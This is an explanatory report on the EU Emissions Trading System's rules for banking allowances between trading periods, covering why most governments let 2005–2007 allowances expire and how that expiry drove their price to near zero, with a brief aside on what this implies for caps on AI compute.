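# Banking restrictions between EU ETS trading periods, and what they imply for compute quotas

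## How unused allowances keep or lose their value

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in rights to emit greenhouse gases. It opened in 2005 and now covers power plants, heavy industry, flights within Europe and shipping. The EU limits the number of these rights, called allowances (EUAs), and firms trade them with one another. The system's founding law, *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), defines an allowance as a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, "during a specified period".

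A firm that emits less than it expected has allowances left when the trading period ends, and whether they are still worth anything depends on the rules for carrying them forward. The EU let the allowances of 2005–2007 expire, and their price fell to almost nothing. From the second trading period onward, it let firms keep unused allowances, and firms carried a large surplus forward while the price stayed above zero. Anyone designing a cap on the computing capacity used for AI would face the same choice about companies' unused entitlements.

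### Cap, allocation, surrender and penalty

The cap is the total number of allowances that the authorities issue for a period. According to EUR-Lex's *EU emissions trading system*, the EU's official summary of the law, the yearly number fell by 1.74% a year from 2013 to 2020 and by 2.2% a year from 2021 to 2023. The cut is 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028. Governments first distribute allowances to firms by giving them away or auctioning them, a step called allocation. Anyone may then hold and trade them, including people who emit nothing.

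Each year, every firm must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted in the previous calendar year, and the authorities then cancel those allowances. Under the 2003 directive, the operator of a plant that emitted 1,000 tonnes in 2006 had until 30 April 2007 to surrender 1,000 allowances. If it had surrendered only 950, it would have paid a penalty of €40 for each of the 50 missing tonnes, or €2,000 in all, and the government would have published its name. It would also have owed the 50 allowances the following year. Because a firm still owes the missing allowances after paying the penalty, the penalty alone does not cap the allowance price. A firm short of allowances at the deadline would pay up to the penalty plus the cost of the allowance it would otherwise have to obtain a year later.

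The EU runs the system in multi-year trading periods, the first of which the European Commission describes as a pilot. National governments set its caps from estimates because nobody yet had reliable figures for the plants' emissions. The second period coincided with the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when EU countries themselves had to meet binding emission limits.

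| Period | Years | Cap | Main form of allocation | Penalty per missing tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2005–2007 | National caps | Almost all free | €40 |
| Phase II | 2008–2012 | National caps | About 90% free | €100 |
| Phase III | 2013–2020 | One EU-wide cap | Auction, with some free | €100, rising with consumer prices |
| Phase IV | 2021–2030 | One EU-wide cap | Auction, with some free | €100, rising with consumer prices |

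In 2026 the European Commission proposed lowering the cap more slowly from 2031, so authorities would keep issuing allowances into the 2040s.

### Banking and borrowing

Banking, or carry-over, means keeping an unused allowance for a later year or period. Borrowing means using an allowance from a later year's allocation to cover a firm's present emissions. The bank is the stock of unused allowances at a given moment. It contained 1,023,494,202 allowances in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

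In *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, Alberola and Chevallier (2007) describe a system in which firms could freely bank and borrow allowances within 2005–2007 and within 2008–2012, but not between the two periods.

Within Phase I, firms could bank allowances without any special provision, because each allowance was valid for emissions in any of the phase's three years. They could also borrow from the next year's allocation, because governments issued each year's allowances by 28 February and firms had until 30 April to surrender allowances for the previous year. A firm could use the new allowances to cover the old year's emissions and make up the shortfall later. *Cross-Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS* documents from transaction records that firms did this. Few other systems have allowed borrowing, for fear that firms would delay cutting emissions and then default.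 The US Acid Rain Program, a market in sulfur dioxide allowances for power plants, allowed unlimited banking but no borrowing.

When Phase I ended in 2007, firms could not use its allowances in Phase II, a rule this report calls the inter-period ban. They also could not cover 2007 emissions with 2008 allowances. The directive as since amended (European Union, 2024) lets firms save allowances across a period boundary but not borrow across it. Allowances issued from 2013 onward never expire, and those issued from 2021 onward can cover only emissions from the first year of their own ten-year period onward.

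When allowances can't be moved between trading periods, their price tends to collapse or spike at the end of a period. Alberola and Chevallier argue that any leftover allowances are worthless at that point, so the price should fall to zero, but that it should rise sharply if emissions have exceeded the supply of allowances.

### The arbitrage rule

Suppose an allowance costs €10 today, traders expect it to cost €21 in a year, and money earns 5%. Buying one now and holding it costs €10.50 in next year's money and brings in €21. Traders will buy until the gap closes, which happens at a price of €20 today if next year's expected price does not move. With free banking, then, today's price cannot stay below the expected later price discounted at the rate of interest:

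P(today) ≥ E[P(later)] / (1 + r)

Here r is the interest rate between the two dates and E denotes an expectation. Lintunen and Kuusela (2015), in *Optimal Management of Markets for Bankable Emission Permits*, describe the effect as a price floor that banking creates without an official minimum price. The ban on banking between periods removes this floor, because an allowance that expires in December has no later price to discount.

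The inequality works in only one direction. If an allowance costs €30 today and traders expect €21 next year, nobody will bank, and the gap can persist because closing it would require borrowing allowances from next year. But whenever somebody is willingly holding a bank, the two sides must be about equal, and the price should rise at about the rate of interest. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who derived it in 1931 for exhaustible resources. Like a banked allowance, ore in the ground earns its owner nothing until it is sold, so the owner leaves it there only if its price is growing as fast as money on deposit.

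Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, review the formal proofs. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, showed that the permit price rises at the rate of interest throughout if firms may both bank and borrow. The price rises more slowly if firms want to borrow but may not. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that the price follows the same interest-rate path for a fixed number of permits, but questioned whether society should want this.

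### Two periods, with and without carry-over

A small example shows how much difference the rule can make. It has two periods, each with a cap of 100 allowances, and an interest rate of zero. If firms use Q allowances in a period, the last one is worth what it would cost to cut that tonne of emissions instead. This is 90 − Q euros in the first period and 150 − Q euros in the second, when demand is higher. Competition sets the price at that value.

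Suppose first that allowances expire. In the first period firms use only 90 allowances even when they are free, so the price is 0 and the other 10 lapse. In the second period firms use all 100, and the price is 150 − 100 = 50.

If firms can bank allowances, they save the 10 spare ones for the second period, when they are worth more. That alone would raise second-period use to 110 and lower its price from 50 to 40, with the first-period price still at 0. Firms that can cut a tonne cheaply in the first period therefore do so and bank the allowance. Each additional allowance banked raises the first-period price by 1 and lowers the second-period price by 1, so the gap of 40 closes after 20 more. Algebraically, equal prices require 90 − Q₁ = 150 − Q₂, and the two caps together require Q₁ + Q₂ = 200, so Q₁ = 70, Q₂ = 130, and the price is 20 in both periods.

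| Rule | Use, first period | Use, second period | Total use | Price, first period | Price, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances expire | 90 | 100 | 190 | 0 | 50 |
| Free banking | 70 | 130 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

Banking evens out the prices by letting firms exceed the second period's cap by 30. Firms gain €850 overall, because they give up 20 units of use in the first period, worth €10 each on average (€200), and get 30 extra units in the second, worth €35 each on average (€1,050). Total use stays within the two caps' combined 200 allowances, but it is 10 higher than under expiry because firms use 10 allowances that would otherwise have expired.

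A positive interest rate changes the numbers only slightly. If the rate between the periods is 10%, the second price must be 1.1 times the first. Prices are then about 19 and 21, and use is about 71 and 129.

Banking also makes the present price respond to news about the future. Suppose traders learn at the outset that second-period demand will be weaker, at 130 − Q. With free banking, the price drops at once from 20 to 10, and firms use 80 allowances in the first period, up from 70. If allowances expire, the first-period price is 0 with or without the news. A game simulation of the EU's timetable by Ehrhart and colleagues (2005), which Alberola and Chevallier cite, produced the same imbalance between periods. With banking banned, players faced a low price and invested too little in cutting emissions during 2005–2007, then faced a price peak and invested too much in 2008–2009.

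### When the bank runs out

The example has only two periods, so it doesn't show how long a bank lasts. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, worked this out for the Acid Rain Program, whose limits were due to tighten in 2000. The cost of cutting another ton would have jumped that year without carry-over, so power plants that can save allowances cut emissions early, then draw down the bank after the tightening until it is empty at date τ.

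Two conditions fix the whole path. Emissions up to τ must add up to the allowances issued up to τ, and at τ itself emissions must have come down to the yearly number issued under the tighter cap. If demand for electricity is steady and the cost of cutting one more ton rises in a straight line, the price before τ follows

P(t) = P(τ) × e^(−r(τ − t))

so that it climbs at the interest rate r and then goes flat. If demand grows, the price keeps rising after τ, but more slowly than interest. The more generous the early cap, the longer the bank lasts. Schennach also found that the exact years in which regulators hand out the early allowances make no difference, provided the bank never empties along the way. Only their total counts.

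Uncertainty changes this path in two opposing ways. Holders of a risky asset want some return for the risk on top of interest, so the expected price has to rise a little faster than r. The chance that the bank will run out pushes the other way. When demand turns out lower than expected, firms can save more allowances, and the price falls only gently. An equal rise in demand draws down the bank, and once it is empty the price has to absorb the rest of the shock, because firms cannot borrow. Holding allowances protects firms against this, and Schennach showed that firms as a group will hold some even when they expect the price to rise by less than the usual return. Firms can therefore bank allowances while the price climbs more slowly than the simple rule implies, which makes the rule harder to test on real prices.

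### Even prices and uneven use

Banking evens out prices, but it can make use either more or less even. In the example, where the caps were equal and demand rose, banking made use more uneven, changing it from 90 and 100 to 70 and 130. If instead the price is 150 − Q in both periods and the cap falls from 130 to 70, firms without carry-over use 130 and then 70, at prices of 20 and 80. With carry-over, they use 100 in each period at a price of 50, so peak use falls from 130 to 100. The Acid Rain Program was closer to this second case.

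How much the timing of emissions matters depends on the pollutant. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a tonne emitted this year does nearly the same damage as a tonne emitted next year, so the damage depends on the total. Kling and Rubin studied a pollutant whose damage depends on the amount released at each moment, not on the accumulated stock. If costs and damages stay the same over time, the best policy for such a pollutant is to cut emissions by the same amount every year. But when the permit price rises at the rate of interest, permits are cheapest at the start, so firms that can move emissions freely in time will in many cases pollute too much early and too little later. Hasegawa and Salant explain that Kling and Rubin even raised the possibility that such a system could leave society worse off than no regulation.

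Their remedy, which they called modified banking, was to pay interest in permits. A firm that banks 100 permits for a year at 5% gets 105 back, and a firm that borrows 100 must repay 105. If that rate equals the ordinary interest rate, firms can hold permits without needing the price to rise, and they lose the incentive to emit early.

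## Why the law let 2005–2007 allowances expire

The EU's 2003 directive let each national government decide whether firms could carry allowances from 2007 into 2008. By late 2006, all but two of the 25 governments had refused. France and Poland had offered their firms a limited form of banking, but both later withdrew it.

### Article 13 and recital 9

Article 13 of the directive, as the European Union adopted it in 2003, made an allowance valid only for emissions in the period for which a government issued it. It required the national authority to cancel any allowances that firms had not surrendered four months into the next period. Phase I allowances were therefore due for cancellation at the start of May 2008, just after the deadline for covering 2007 emissions, so firms could still use them for the last year of the phase.

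A government permits banking by cancelling the old allowance and giving the holder a new one, valid for the new period. Under Article 13, governments "may" do this for allowances left over from 2005–2007 and "shall" do it for those left over from every later period. The ban on carrying 2005–2007 allowances into the next period therefore resulted from many national decisions not to use this option.

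The difference between the two transitions goes back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). The Commission wanted banking to be compulsory after 2008 so that firms would not be "dispossessed" of allowances they had saved. It argued that firms would hesitate to keep a safety cushion if they doubted their savings would survive. They might also rush to sell allowances out of a country that looked likely to miss its Kyoto target, widening its shortfall. The Commission added that banking between five-year periods did not harm the environment.

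A firm with spare allowances at the end of 2007 could have made the first two of these arguments equally well. But the Commission regarded 2005–2007 as a preliminary phase because governments had no binding emission limits before 2008.

The European Union also gave governments a middle course in recital 9, one of the numbered reasons at the head of the law. A government could choose to replace only those allowances that matched emission cuts the holder had made in that government's country during 2005–2007. Under such a rule in France, a firm could carry forward 5,000 allowances it had saved by modernising a French boiler, but a trader could not carry forward 5,000 bought from a German power plant.

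### What a carried-over allowance would have cost a government

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each government with a target had a fixed number of assigned amount units (AAUs) for 2008–2012, each worth one tonne of emissions. These units had to cover the whole country's emissions, including those from cars, homes and farms. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2216/2004* (2004), which set the rules for the electronic registries, tied the replacement of leftover allowances to this stock. On 1 May 2008, each national registry's administrator was to cancel the leftover allowances. If the government instructed it to, the administrator would then convert an equal number of AAUs from the government's account into new allowances by adding a code to each one.

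A Phase I allowance had no Kyoto unit behind it, so a government that replaced one gave up a unit of its 2008–2012 limit and got nothing back. In the 2013 transition, under the same regulation, the administrator would instead remove the code from each leftover Phase II allowance, which returned an AAU to the government, and then create the replacement from a unit of the following period. The government would get back one unit for each it handed out, although Kyoto's carry-over rules determined what it could do with the returned unit.

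Suppose a country's Kyoto limit for the five years is 500 million tonnes. It plans to allocate 200 million to plants in the EU ETS and leave 300 million for the rest of the economy. If firms carry over 10 million allowances from Phase I, the plants can emit 210 million tonnes. To stay within its limit, the government must then hold the rest of the economy to 290 million, issue 10 million fewer new allowances, or buy 10 million Kyoto units abroad.

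Schleich and Betz (2005), in *Incentives for energy efficiency and innovation in the European Emission Trading System*, explained that a government might refuse unrestricted banking because it could then miss its national target unless sectors outside the system made up the difference. Quick cuts were hard to achieve in those sectors. *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006), the European Commission's guidance on the Phase II caps, noted that transport emissions had grown significantly over the previous decade and that measures to reduce them took considerable time to work.

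Many member states were already emitting more than their Kyoto targets allowed. *An Early Assessment of National Allocation Plans for Phase 2* (Rogge, Schleich and Betz, 2006) compared the 2004 emissions of 16 member states with those targets. Germany was about 43 million tonnes a year above its target, and Italy and Spain were each nearly 100 million above theirs.

Alberola and Chevallier list a further constraint, the commitment period reserve. This Kyoto rule was meant to stop countries from selling units they would later need, and it generally required a country to keep about 90% of its assigned amount in its registry. A replacement allowance was a Kyoto unit in private hands, and its owner could sell it abroad. If firms had carried over many allowances and then sold them to other countries, the government could have come close to the minimum and been unable to let more units leave.

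Governments also had to decide on banking before they knew how large the bank would be. The European Commission's *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005) set a deadline of 30 June 2006 for Phase II plans and ruled out amendments after 31 December 2006, except those the Commission required. By then firms had reported emissions for only one of the three Phase I years. Governments would learn the bank's final size only when firms surrendered allowances for 2007, in the spring of 2008. The Commission also required governments to fix both the total allocation and each plant's share before the period began, and it rejected almost all later adjustments. A government that allowed unlimited banking would therefore have committed an unknown number of Kyoto units, with little power to correct its plan afterwards.

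### Why governments with room to spare also refused

The Kyoto limit explains why Germany or Spain refused banking better than it explains why Sweden or Estonia did. Rogge and colleagues found that France, Greece, Sweden and the UK had already reached their targets in 2004, and that the new member states would meet theirs easily. The two countries that offered banking were both below their limits, France by about 8 million tonnes a year and Poland by nearly 147 million, which probably helped. But the UK refused banking even though it was slightly further below its limit than France.

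In *Banning banking in EU emissions trading?*, Schleich, Ehrhart and colleagues (2004) used game theory to argue that, under reasonable assumptions, governments deciding separately would end up with an EU-wide ban on banking. The result could be a prisoners' dilemma, in which each government does better by banning banking whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all allowed it. They advised governments to coordinate their decisions.

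The trading rules suggest one way this could happen. Phase I allowances moved freely across borders, but Kyoto units would accompany allowances across borders only from 2008. If France alone had replaced every leftover allowance in its registry, firms and traders across the EU would have had good reason to move their surplus into French accounts before the deadline. France would then have spent its own Kyoto units on allowances that Germany or Italy had issued too generously. *Cancellation and replacement* (2007), the amended registry article, covers Phase I allowances held in a national registry regardless of which registry issued them, and it leaves replacement optional.

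Recital 9 let a government protect itself against such an inflow by refusing to replace allowances that did not match cuts made at home. But even a government that replaced only the allowances matching domestic cuts used up Kyoto units it could have kept or sold, while governments that refused banking gave up none.

### France and Poland

The French and Polish plans for Phase I limited what a firm could carry over. According to Schleich and Betz, each firm's limit depended on emission reductions from actual investments. France set the maximum at the difference between a plant's original allocation and its actual emissions. A plant that received 100,000 allowances and emitted 92,000 tonnes could carry forward at most 8,000. Buying another 5,000 would not have raised that limit, so nobody could profit by buying cheap allowances just before they expired.

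In guidance published on 29 November 2006, the Commission called banking a sound design element in principle and confirmed that member states could decide whether to allow it from 2007 to 2008. But it attached conditions that made the option much less attractive.

One reason concerned the cap. The Commission would accept banking into Phase II only if a government deducted the banked allowances from the total that the Commission had approved. In 2001, the Commission had proposed the opposite for later transitions, with governments issuing replacement allowances on top of the normal allocation. A French or Polish firm could still have kept its banked allowances, but other plants in the same country would have received fewer as a result.

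The other condition came from the EU's rules on state aid, meaning public support that favours some firms over their competitors. A government that handed out replacement allowances for free was giving away Kyoto units that it could have sold. The Commission therefore required governments to notify it of any banking provisions. It warned that it would probably find the aid unlawful unless the recipients had made "proven real emission reductions" during Phase I. The French formula would have been hard to justify under this test, because a plant can emit less than its allocation without having cut its emissions.

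France had submitted its first Phase II plan in September 2006, with a cap of 155.6 million tonnes a year. According to dates that Alberola and Chevallier collected, it withdrew the plan on 28 November, the day before the Commission issued its guidance and its first ten decisions. It submitted a new plan at the end of the year. On 26 March 2007 the European Commission (2007) accepted the new cap of 132.8 million tonnes, about 15% below the original, on condition that France made one technical change. France then approved the plan by decree.

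On the same day, the Commission also ruled on Poland's plan, cutting the yearly cap from the 284.6 million tonnes Poland had asked for to 208.5 million (European Commission, *Emissions trading*, 2007). The decision also covered banking (Court of First Instance, *Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities*, 2009). Poland had to lower its yearly cap by one fifth of any allowances it issued under the replacement clause of Article 13. If it had replaced 10 million Phase I allowances, for instance, its cap would have fallen by 2 million in each of the five years, or 10 million in total.

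Alberola and Chevallier write that the Commission validated the ban on banking in its decisions of 26 March 2007, but the Polish decision sets terms for banking and does not prohibit it. The bans were imposed by national governments. France and Poland abandoned banking while negotiating their Phase II plans, and Alberola and Chevallier tested whether these two reversals had affected allowance prices.

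The Commission still put real pressure on both governments. It could reject their plans, and both ended up with much smaller Phase II caps than they had first requested. A smaller cap would have made it harder to take allowances from other plants and set them aside for banking. Poland challenged the Commission's decision in court in May 2007, and the Court annulled the whole decision on 23 September 2009, more than sixteen months after the date for replacing Phase I allowances.

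### Trial errors and early cuts

Alberola and Chevallier suggest that the EU gave up banking in Phase I to keep the flaws of a learning period out of Phase II. There is a good case for this, because the first verified figures showed how far off the estimates behind the Phase I caps were. According to the Commission, plants emitted just over 2 billion tonnes in 2005, while the average yearly allocation was close to 2.2 billion. Unrestricted banking would have carried the surplus into Phase II, adding to supply in the years when the Kyoto limits applied.

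Carrying allowances over would also have undone part of the correction. The Commission based the largest Phase II cap it would accept for each country on that country's verified 2005 emissions, adjusted for expected economic growth and the expected fall in emissions per unit of output. Allowances left over from the old estimates would have let firms exceed these caps, which were based on better data. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)16* (2008), the Commission later counted free trade in allowances across the EU and working systems for monitoring emissions and recording transactions as Phase I's successes. None of these depended on firms keeping their spare allowances.

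The European Commission's *On Commission Decisions of 7 July 2004 concerning national allocation plans* (2004), published before trading began, already described 2005–2007 as a period designed for learning, so the Commission did not invent the trial label to excuse the surplus. The ban is harder to attribute to foresight about errors, because most governments had chosen it by early 2005, more than a year before anyone had verified emissions to compare with the caps, and the reasons that researchers recorded at the time concern Kyoto. Some observers did foresee the surplus. Schleich and Betz warned in 2005 that generous allocation together with the ban would keep the price low and might push it towards zero by the end of the period, which they considered an argument against the ban.

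The Commission's deduction rule could also have protected the Phase II cap without a ban. It would have kept total supply unchanged while allowing some Phase I allowances to keep their value. The practical drawback was that the Commission refused to let governments adjust allocations afterwards, so a government would have had to set aside a fixed number of allowances before it knew how many firms would claim. It could have divided this reserve among the claimants, but it would have had to explain to the operators of all other plants why their allocations were smaller.

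The main objection to the ban is that it punished firms that had cut their emissions early. Two plants might each have had 10,000 spare allowances at the end of 2007, one because it had paid for a more efficient boiler and the other because its government had overestimated its output. Under the ban, both would have lost these allowances, although only the first had spent money to reduce emissions.

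Recital 9, the French and Polish conditions and the Commission's test of proven reductions were all meant to distinguish these two plants. To do this properly, an authority needs to know what the first plant would have emitted with its old boiler. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked systematic, comparable figures for the years before 2005 because emissions had not yet been independently verified under the directive. A government could have asked for invoices and engineering calculations for each investment, but across thousands of plants this would have been slow and open to dispute. The French measure, the gap between allocation and emissions, would by itself have treated the two plants alike.

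How much the first plant lost depended on when it acted. If it had installed the boiler in 2005, it could have sold its spare allowances for more than €20 each during at least part of the time until April 2006, and the ban would not have affected that income. The ban hurt firms that saved their allowances for later and firms that cut emissions towards the end of the phase, when selling allowances earned almost nothing. It also weakened the case for new equipment, because firms could not carry the allowances that the equipment freed up into Phase II. However, Schleich and Betz note that banking can also have the opposite effect, because firms that start the next period with banked allowances may adopt less new technology then.

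A new boiler keeps saving fuel and reducing emissions after 2007, so the firm could still benefit in Phase II by needing fewer allowances. That benefit would disappear if the government gave the plant fewer allowances because its emissions had fallen. The Commission foresaw this and, in its 2005 guidance, told governments not to base individual plants' Phase II allocations on Phase I emissions. It considered this enough to recognise early action. The rule protected a plant's future share but not the allowances already in its account. The Commission also didn't apply the principle to whole countries. It calculated national caps from 2005 emissions, so a country whose plants had cut early had a smaller total to divide among them.

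Some experimental evidence suggests that the ban was inefficient as well as unfair. Schleich and colleagues studied a ban under lenient initial targets in a simulation in Germany with companies and a control group of students. They concluded that an EU-wide ban would cause efficiency losses beyond those caused directly by firms' inability to shift emissions cuts over time. Such a simulation can show how traders might misjudge the timetable, but it can't measure how much real firms lost.

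The objection is therefore strongest against a complete ban and weaker against the partial rules that France and Poland first adopted. But a partial rule required either reliable data on individual plants, which did not exist, or accepting that firms would carry over some accidental surplus, which would be deducted from other firms' allocations. Firms in most of the EU knew from about the start of trading that their allowances would expire, and could sell or invest accordingly. French and Polish firms had less warning, and any that had invested expecting to keep the allowances they saved did not learn otherwise until late in the phase, when the price was already falling.

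## The fall of the allowance price to zero, 2006–2008

The price of Phase I allowances began to fall in the last week of April 2006, dropping from €30 to about €13 in five days. This was seven months before France withdrew its plan to let firms bank some of them for Phase II. The price partly recovered over the summer, then fell again, to about €0.10 by the autumn of 2007. For most of that time, an allowance for delivery in December 2008, which also covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, cost about €20.

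### From €31 to ten cents

Phase I opened in January 2005 with allowances priced within the €8–12 range that analysts had expected. Five months later the price was €20. Analysts attributed the rise to a cold end to the winter, a dry summer in southern Europe, and expensive oil and gas, which made coal more attractive to power companies. Many also watched the switching price, the allowance price at which it pays a power company to burn gas instead of coal. The switching price was always above the actual price, which encouraged people to think allowances were still cheap. On 21 April 2006 a guest editorial in the newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* was headlined "CO2 price still too low".

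With hindsight, Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, point to an imbalance between buyers and sellers. Many western European governments had assigned the whole expected shortage to power companies, which could switch fuels and faced little competition from outside the EU. They had to buy allowances for their current emissions, and they bought more to cover electricity they had already sold for later delivery (hedging demand). Factories and eastern European plants had allowances to spare, but nothing forced them to sell. Some could not have delivered allowances anyway because their countries' registries were not yet open; Poland's opened only in July 2006.

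*Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase* (2007), from the French think tank Ifri, argued that nobody had convincingly explained the prices before May 2006, since they had never been high enough to make switching from coal to gas worthwhile. That is probably too strong. Ellerman and Joskow cite a simulation of the European power system by Delarue and colleagues, which estimated that power companies cut emissions by 88 million tonnes in 2005, partly by switching from coal to gas in Germany. Some plants could evidently switch at a lower price than the representative plant in the analysts' calculations.

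The fall began with the first national reports on 2005 emissions. On Tuesday 25 April 2006 the Czech and Dutch governments published theirs, and the allowance price closed near €27, down from a record €31 the week before, according to the German trade publication Energie & Management (2006). The news agency AFP reported prices of €23.40 on Wednesday, €16.50 on Thursday and €13.19 at Friday's close (Ingham and Angleys, 2006). By then France, Estonia and the Belgian region of Wallonia had also reported emissions below their allocations. Spain had exceeded its allocation, but by less than traders expected.

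These six reports covered only about a quarter of EU emissions. But traders had reason to suspect that other governments had also overestimated emissions, because every government had set its cap from estimates and nearly all of the first few to check had estimated too high. Alberola and Chevallier searched the price series for a break without fixing its date beforehand, and placed it at 20 April, just before the reports. They also cite a calculation that 54% of the adjustment in the price for immediate delivery took place within four days of 24 April.

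The price fell to €11.50 on 2 May but recovered to €14.20 later in the month, according to IEMA (2006), a professional body for environmental managers. On 12 May the Commission mistakenly published the figures for most countries in a database three days early. They indicated a surplus of 67.5 million tonnes, and Energie & Management's *Commodities* (2006) reported that the contract for December 2006 fell from €12.50 to about €9 that day. *Data Leaks Shake Up Carbon Trade* (Timmons, 2006) gave a low of €8.60 and noted that only 30 or 40 companies traded on any day, so a few large sales could move the price a long way.

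The official figures followed on 15 May, in a Commission announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006). They covered the 21 countries with working registries; Poland was among the four still missing. Plants in those 21 countries had emitted 1,785.3 million tonnes and received 1,829.5 million allowances, a surplus of about 44 million. Governments were holding back another 73.4 million allowances a year, mainly for new plants. British plants were short by 33 million allowances and Spanish plants by 19 million, while German plants had 21 million to spare and French plants 19 million. Ellerman and Joskow's later count for all 25 countries puts the 2005 surplus at 81 million, not counting reserves.

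A surprise of a few per cent had such a large effect partly because it came late, after 16 of the phase's 36 months. If the surplus had come to light in the first summer, firms would have had more time to use it up, and a hard winter or high gas prices would have been more likely to absorb it. Plants in the US markets for sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides report every quarter, and after the April price fall, banks and traders asked the Commission for quarterly reporting too.

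By September 2006 the price was back above €15, but it then fell steadily. On 8 January 2007, with mild weather and falling fuel prices, allowances for delivery that December reached €3.85, according to Energie & Management's *Commodities* (2007), and the bank UBS cut its forecast for the year's average from €5 to €3, which was still far too high. By March the price was close to zero. When governments published the 2006 emissions in April, traders hardly reacted, because the figures could no longer change anyone's view of the outcome.

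### Two prices for one tonne

Most trading was in futures, contracts in which buyer and seller agree a price in advance for allowances to be delivered in December of a stated year. On 8 January 2007, the December 2007 price was €3.85 and the December 2008 price was €14.40. If traders had been free to bank 2007 allowances for use in 2008, they would have closed almost all of this gap by buying the cheaper allowances and keeping them.

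The ban on banking between periods made this trade impossible, because the seller of a December 2008 contract had to deliver a Phase II allowance and could not convert a Phase I allowance into one. The two allowances were therefore different goods, although each permitted one tonne of emissions. A Phase I allowance was useful only if emissions in 2005–2007 threatened to exceed the Phase I cap, and a Phase II allowance only if emissions from 2008 onward threatened to exceed a later cap.

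Before April 2006, the price gap ran the other way, with Phase I allowances trading above Phase II allowances. A power company that feared a shortage in 2007 could not use cheaper 2008 allowances, because the rules also forbade borrowing from Phase II.

Some news still affected both prices. The April 2006 reports suggested that plants emitted less than anyone had assumed, which mattered for Phase II as well. According to Ellerman and Joskow, the Phase I price halved, while the Phase II price fell by a third, from over €30 to about €20. They calculate that the annualized volatility of December 2006 contracts was 161% in the second quarter of 2006, against 91% for December 2008 contracts. The two were about equally volatile in the other quarters.

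From the autumn of 2006, the prices of Phase I and Phase II allowances responded to different things. The Commission insisted on smaller caps for 2008–2012, which supported the price of Phase II allowances but not the price of the expiring Phase I allowances. Once power companies were selling electricity for delivery in 2008, they switched to buying Phase II allowances to hedge those sales. As demand for Phase I allowances shrank, firms that had kept spare ones as a precaution realised they would not need them and began to sell.

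In autumn 2007, three months before Phase I ended, Ifri put the Phase I price at around 10 cents and the December 2008 price at €20. By the time the 2007 emissions figures came out the following spring, 2008 allowances cost €23.40, according to India Environment Portal's *EU Industry Carbon Emissions Flat In 2007* (2008).

### The value of an allowance on its last day

Firms could use Phase I allowances until 30 April 2008, the deadline for covering their 2007 emissions. If there were more allowances than firms needed on that day, a spare allowance was worth nothing.

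If the market was short of Phase I allowances, some firm would be unable to cover all its emissions. For each uncovered tonne, it would pay a €40 penalty and also owe a Phase II allowance. With Phase II allowances at €20, it would pay up to €60 for a Phase I allowance before the deadline. The final value of a Phase I allowance was therefore zero if the market had a surplus, or €40 plus the price of a Phase II allowance if it had a deficit. A surplus or deficit of a few million tonnes, in a market of more than six billion, could determine which.

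In 2006 the economists Denny Ellerman and John Parsons used this to read the shortage probability from market prices. Call the probability q. A Phase I allowance is worth €40 plus the Phase II price with probability q, and nothing otherwise. If traders pay what they expect it to be worth on average, then

P(2007 delivery) = q × (€40 + P(2008 delivery)) + (1 − q) × €0

and therefore

q = P(2007 delivery) / (€40 + P(2008 delivery))

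Because both prices are for future delivery, interest largely drops out.

| Date | 2007 delivery | 2008 delivery | Value if short | Shortage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the fall, April 2006 | about €30 | about €30 | €70 | 43% |
| A week later | about €15 | about €20 | €60 | 25% |
| 8 January 2007 | €3.85 | €14.40 | €54.40 | 7% |
| Autumn 2007 | about €0.10 | about €20 | €60 | 0.2% |

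The autumn 2007 row uses the price for immediate delivery, which by then was practically the same thing. The first two probabilities are approximate because the April 2006 prices are round figures.

On this reading, a chance of shortage just over 40% was enough to support a price of €30, because the loss in a shortage would have been so large. Each percentage point of probability added 60 to 70 cents to the price, which helps to explain why national reports covering a quarter of emissions could move it by several euros a day. Most of the April fall came from the lower chance of a shortage. If the Phase II price had stayed at €30 and only the probability had dropped to 25%, the Phase I price would still have fallen to €17.50, rather than €15.

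The same arithmetic explains the long price decline after September 2006. An allowance with a fixed expiry date loses value as uncertainty shrinks, even without dramatic news. Each mild month made it less likely that the surplus would disappear before the allowances expired.

The ratio probably overstates the probability somewhat. In a Phase I shortage, emissions would have been high and firms would have entered Phase II owing allowances, so Phase II allowances would have cost more than their futures price. If they had cost €35 instead of €20, a Phase I price of €15 would imply a probability of 20%, not 25%. Power companies may also have paid extra for protection against a shortage, as people do for insurance.

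This way of pricing is consistent with power companies switching fuels to cut emissions. A company will cut emissions as long as each tonne costs less to cut than the price of an allowance, and each tonne it cuts makes a shortage slightly less likely. The price can equal both the cost of the last tonne cut and the expected value of an allowance at the deadline.

### Why the price did not settle in between

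Before the price fell, Ellerman (2005) described the two possible final values in *EU ETS Allowance Pricing in the Absence of (Explicit) Banking*, a presentation given in Cambridge in December 2005, but did not expect either to occur. Ellerman compared the random variation in emissions, from weather, fuel prices and economic activity, with the amount by which firms could still adjust. The price would settle smoothly at a single value if firms could adjust by more than the random variation, and would otherwise go to one extreme or the other.

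Ellerman judged the extremes unlikely because firms could get round the ban through what he called surrogate banking. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, investors earned credits for emission cuts in developing countries, and EU firms could use those credits in either phase. If Phase I allowances became cheap, a firm holding credits would surrender allowances for 2007 and save the credits for 2008. A cement maker could also run its kilns harder in late 2007, cover the emissions with cheap allowances, and sell the cement in 2008. Both practices would increase demand for Phase I allowances, and he expected this to move the 2007 price towards the 2008 price.

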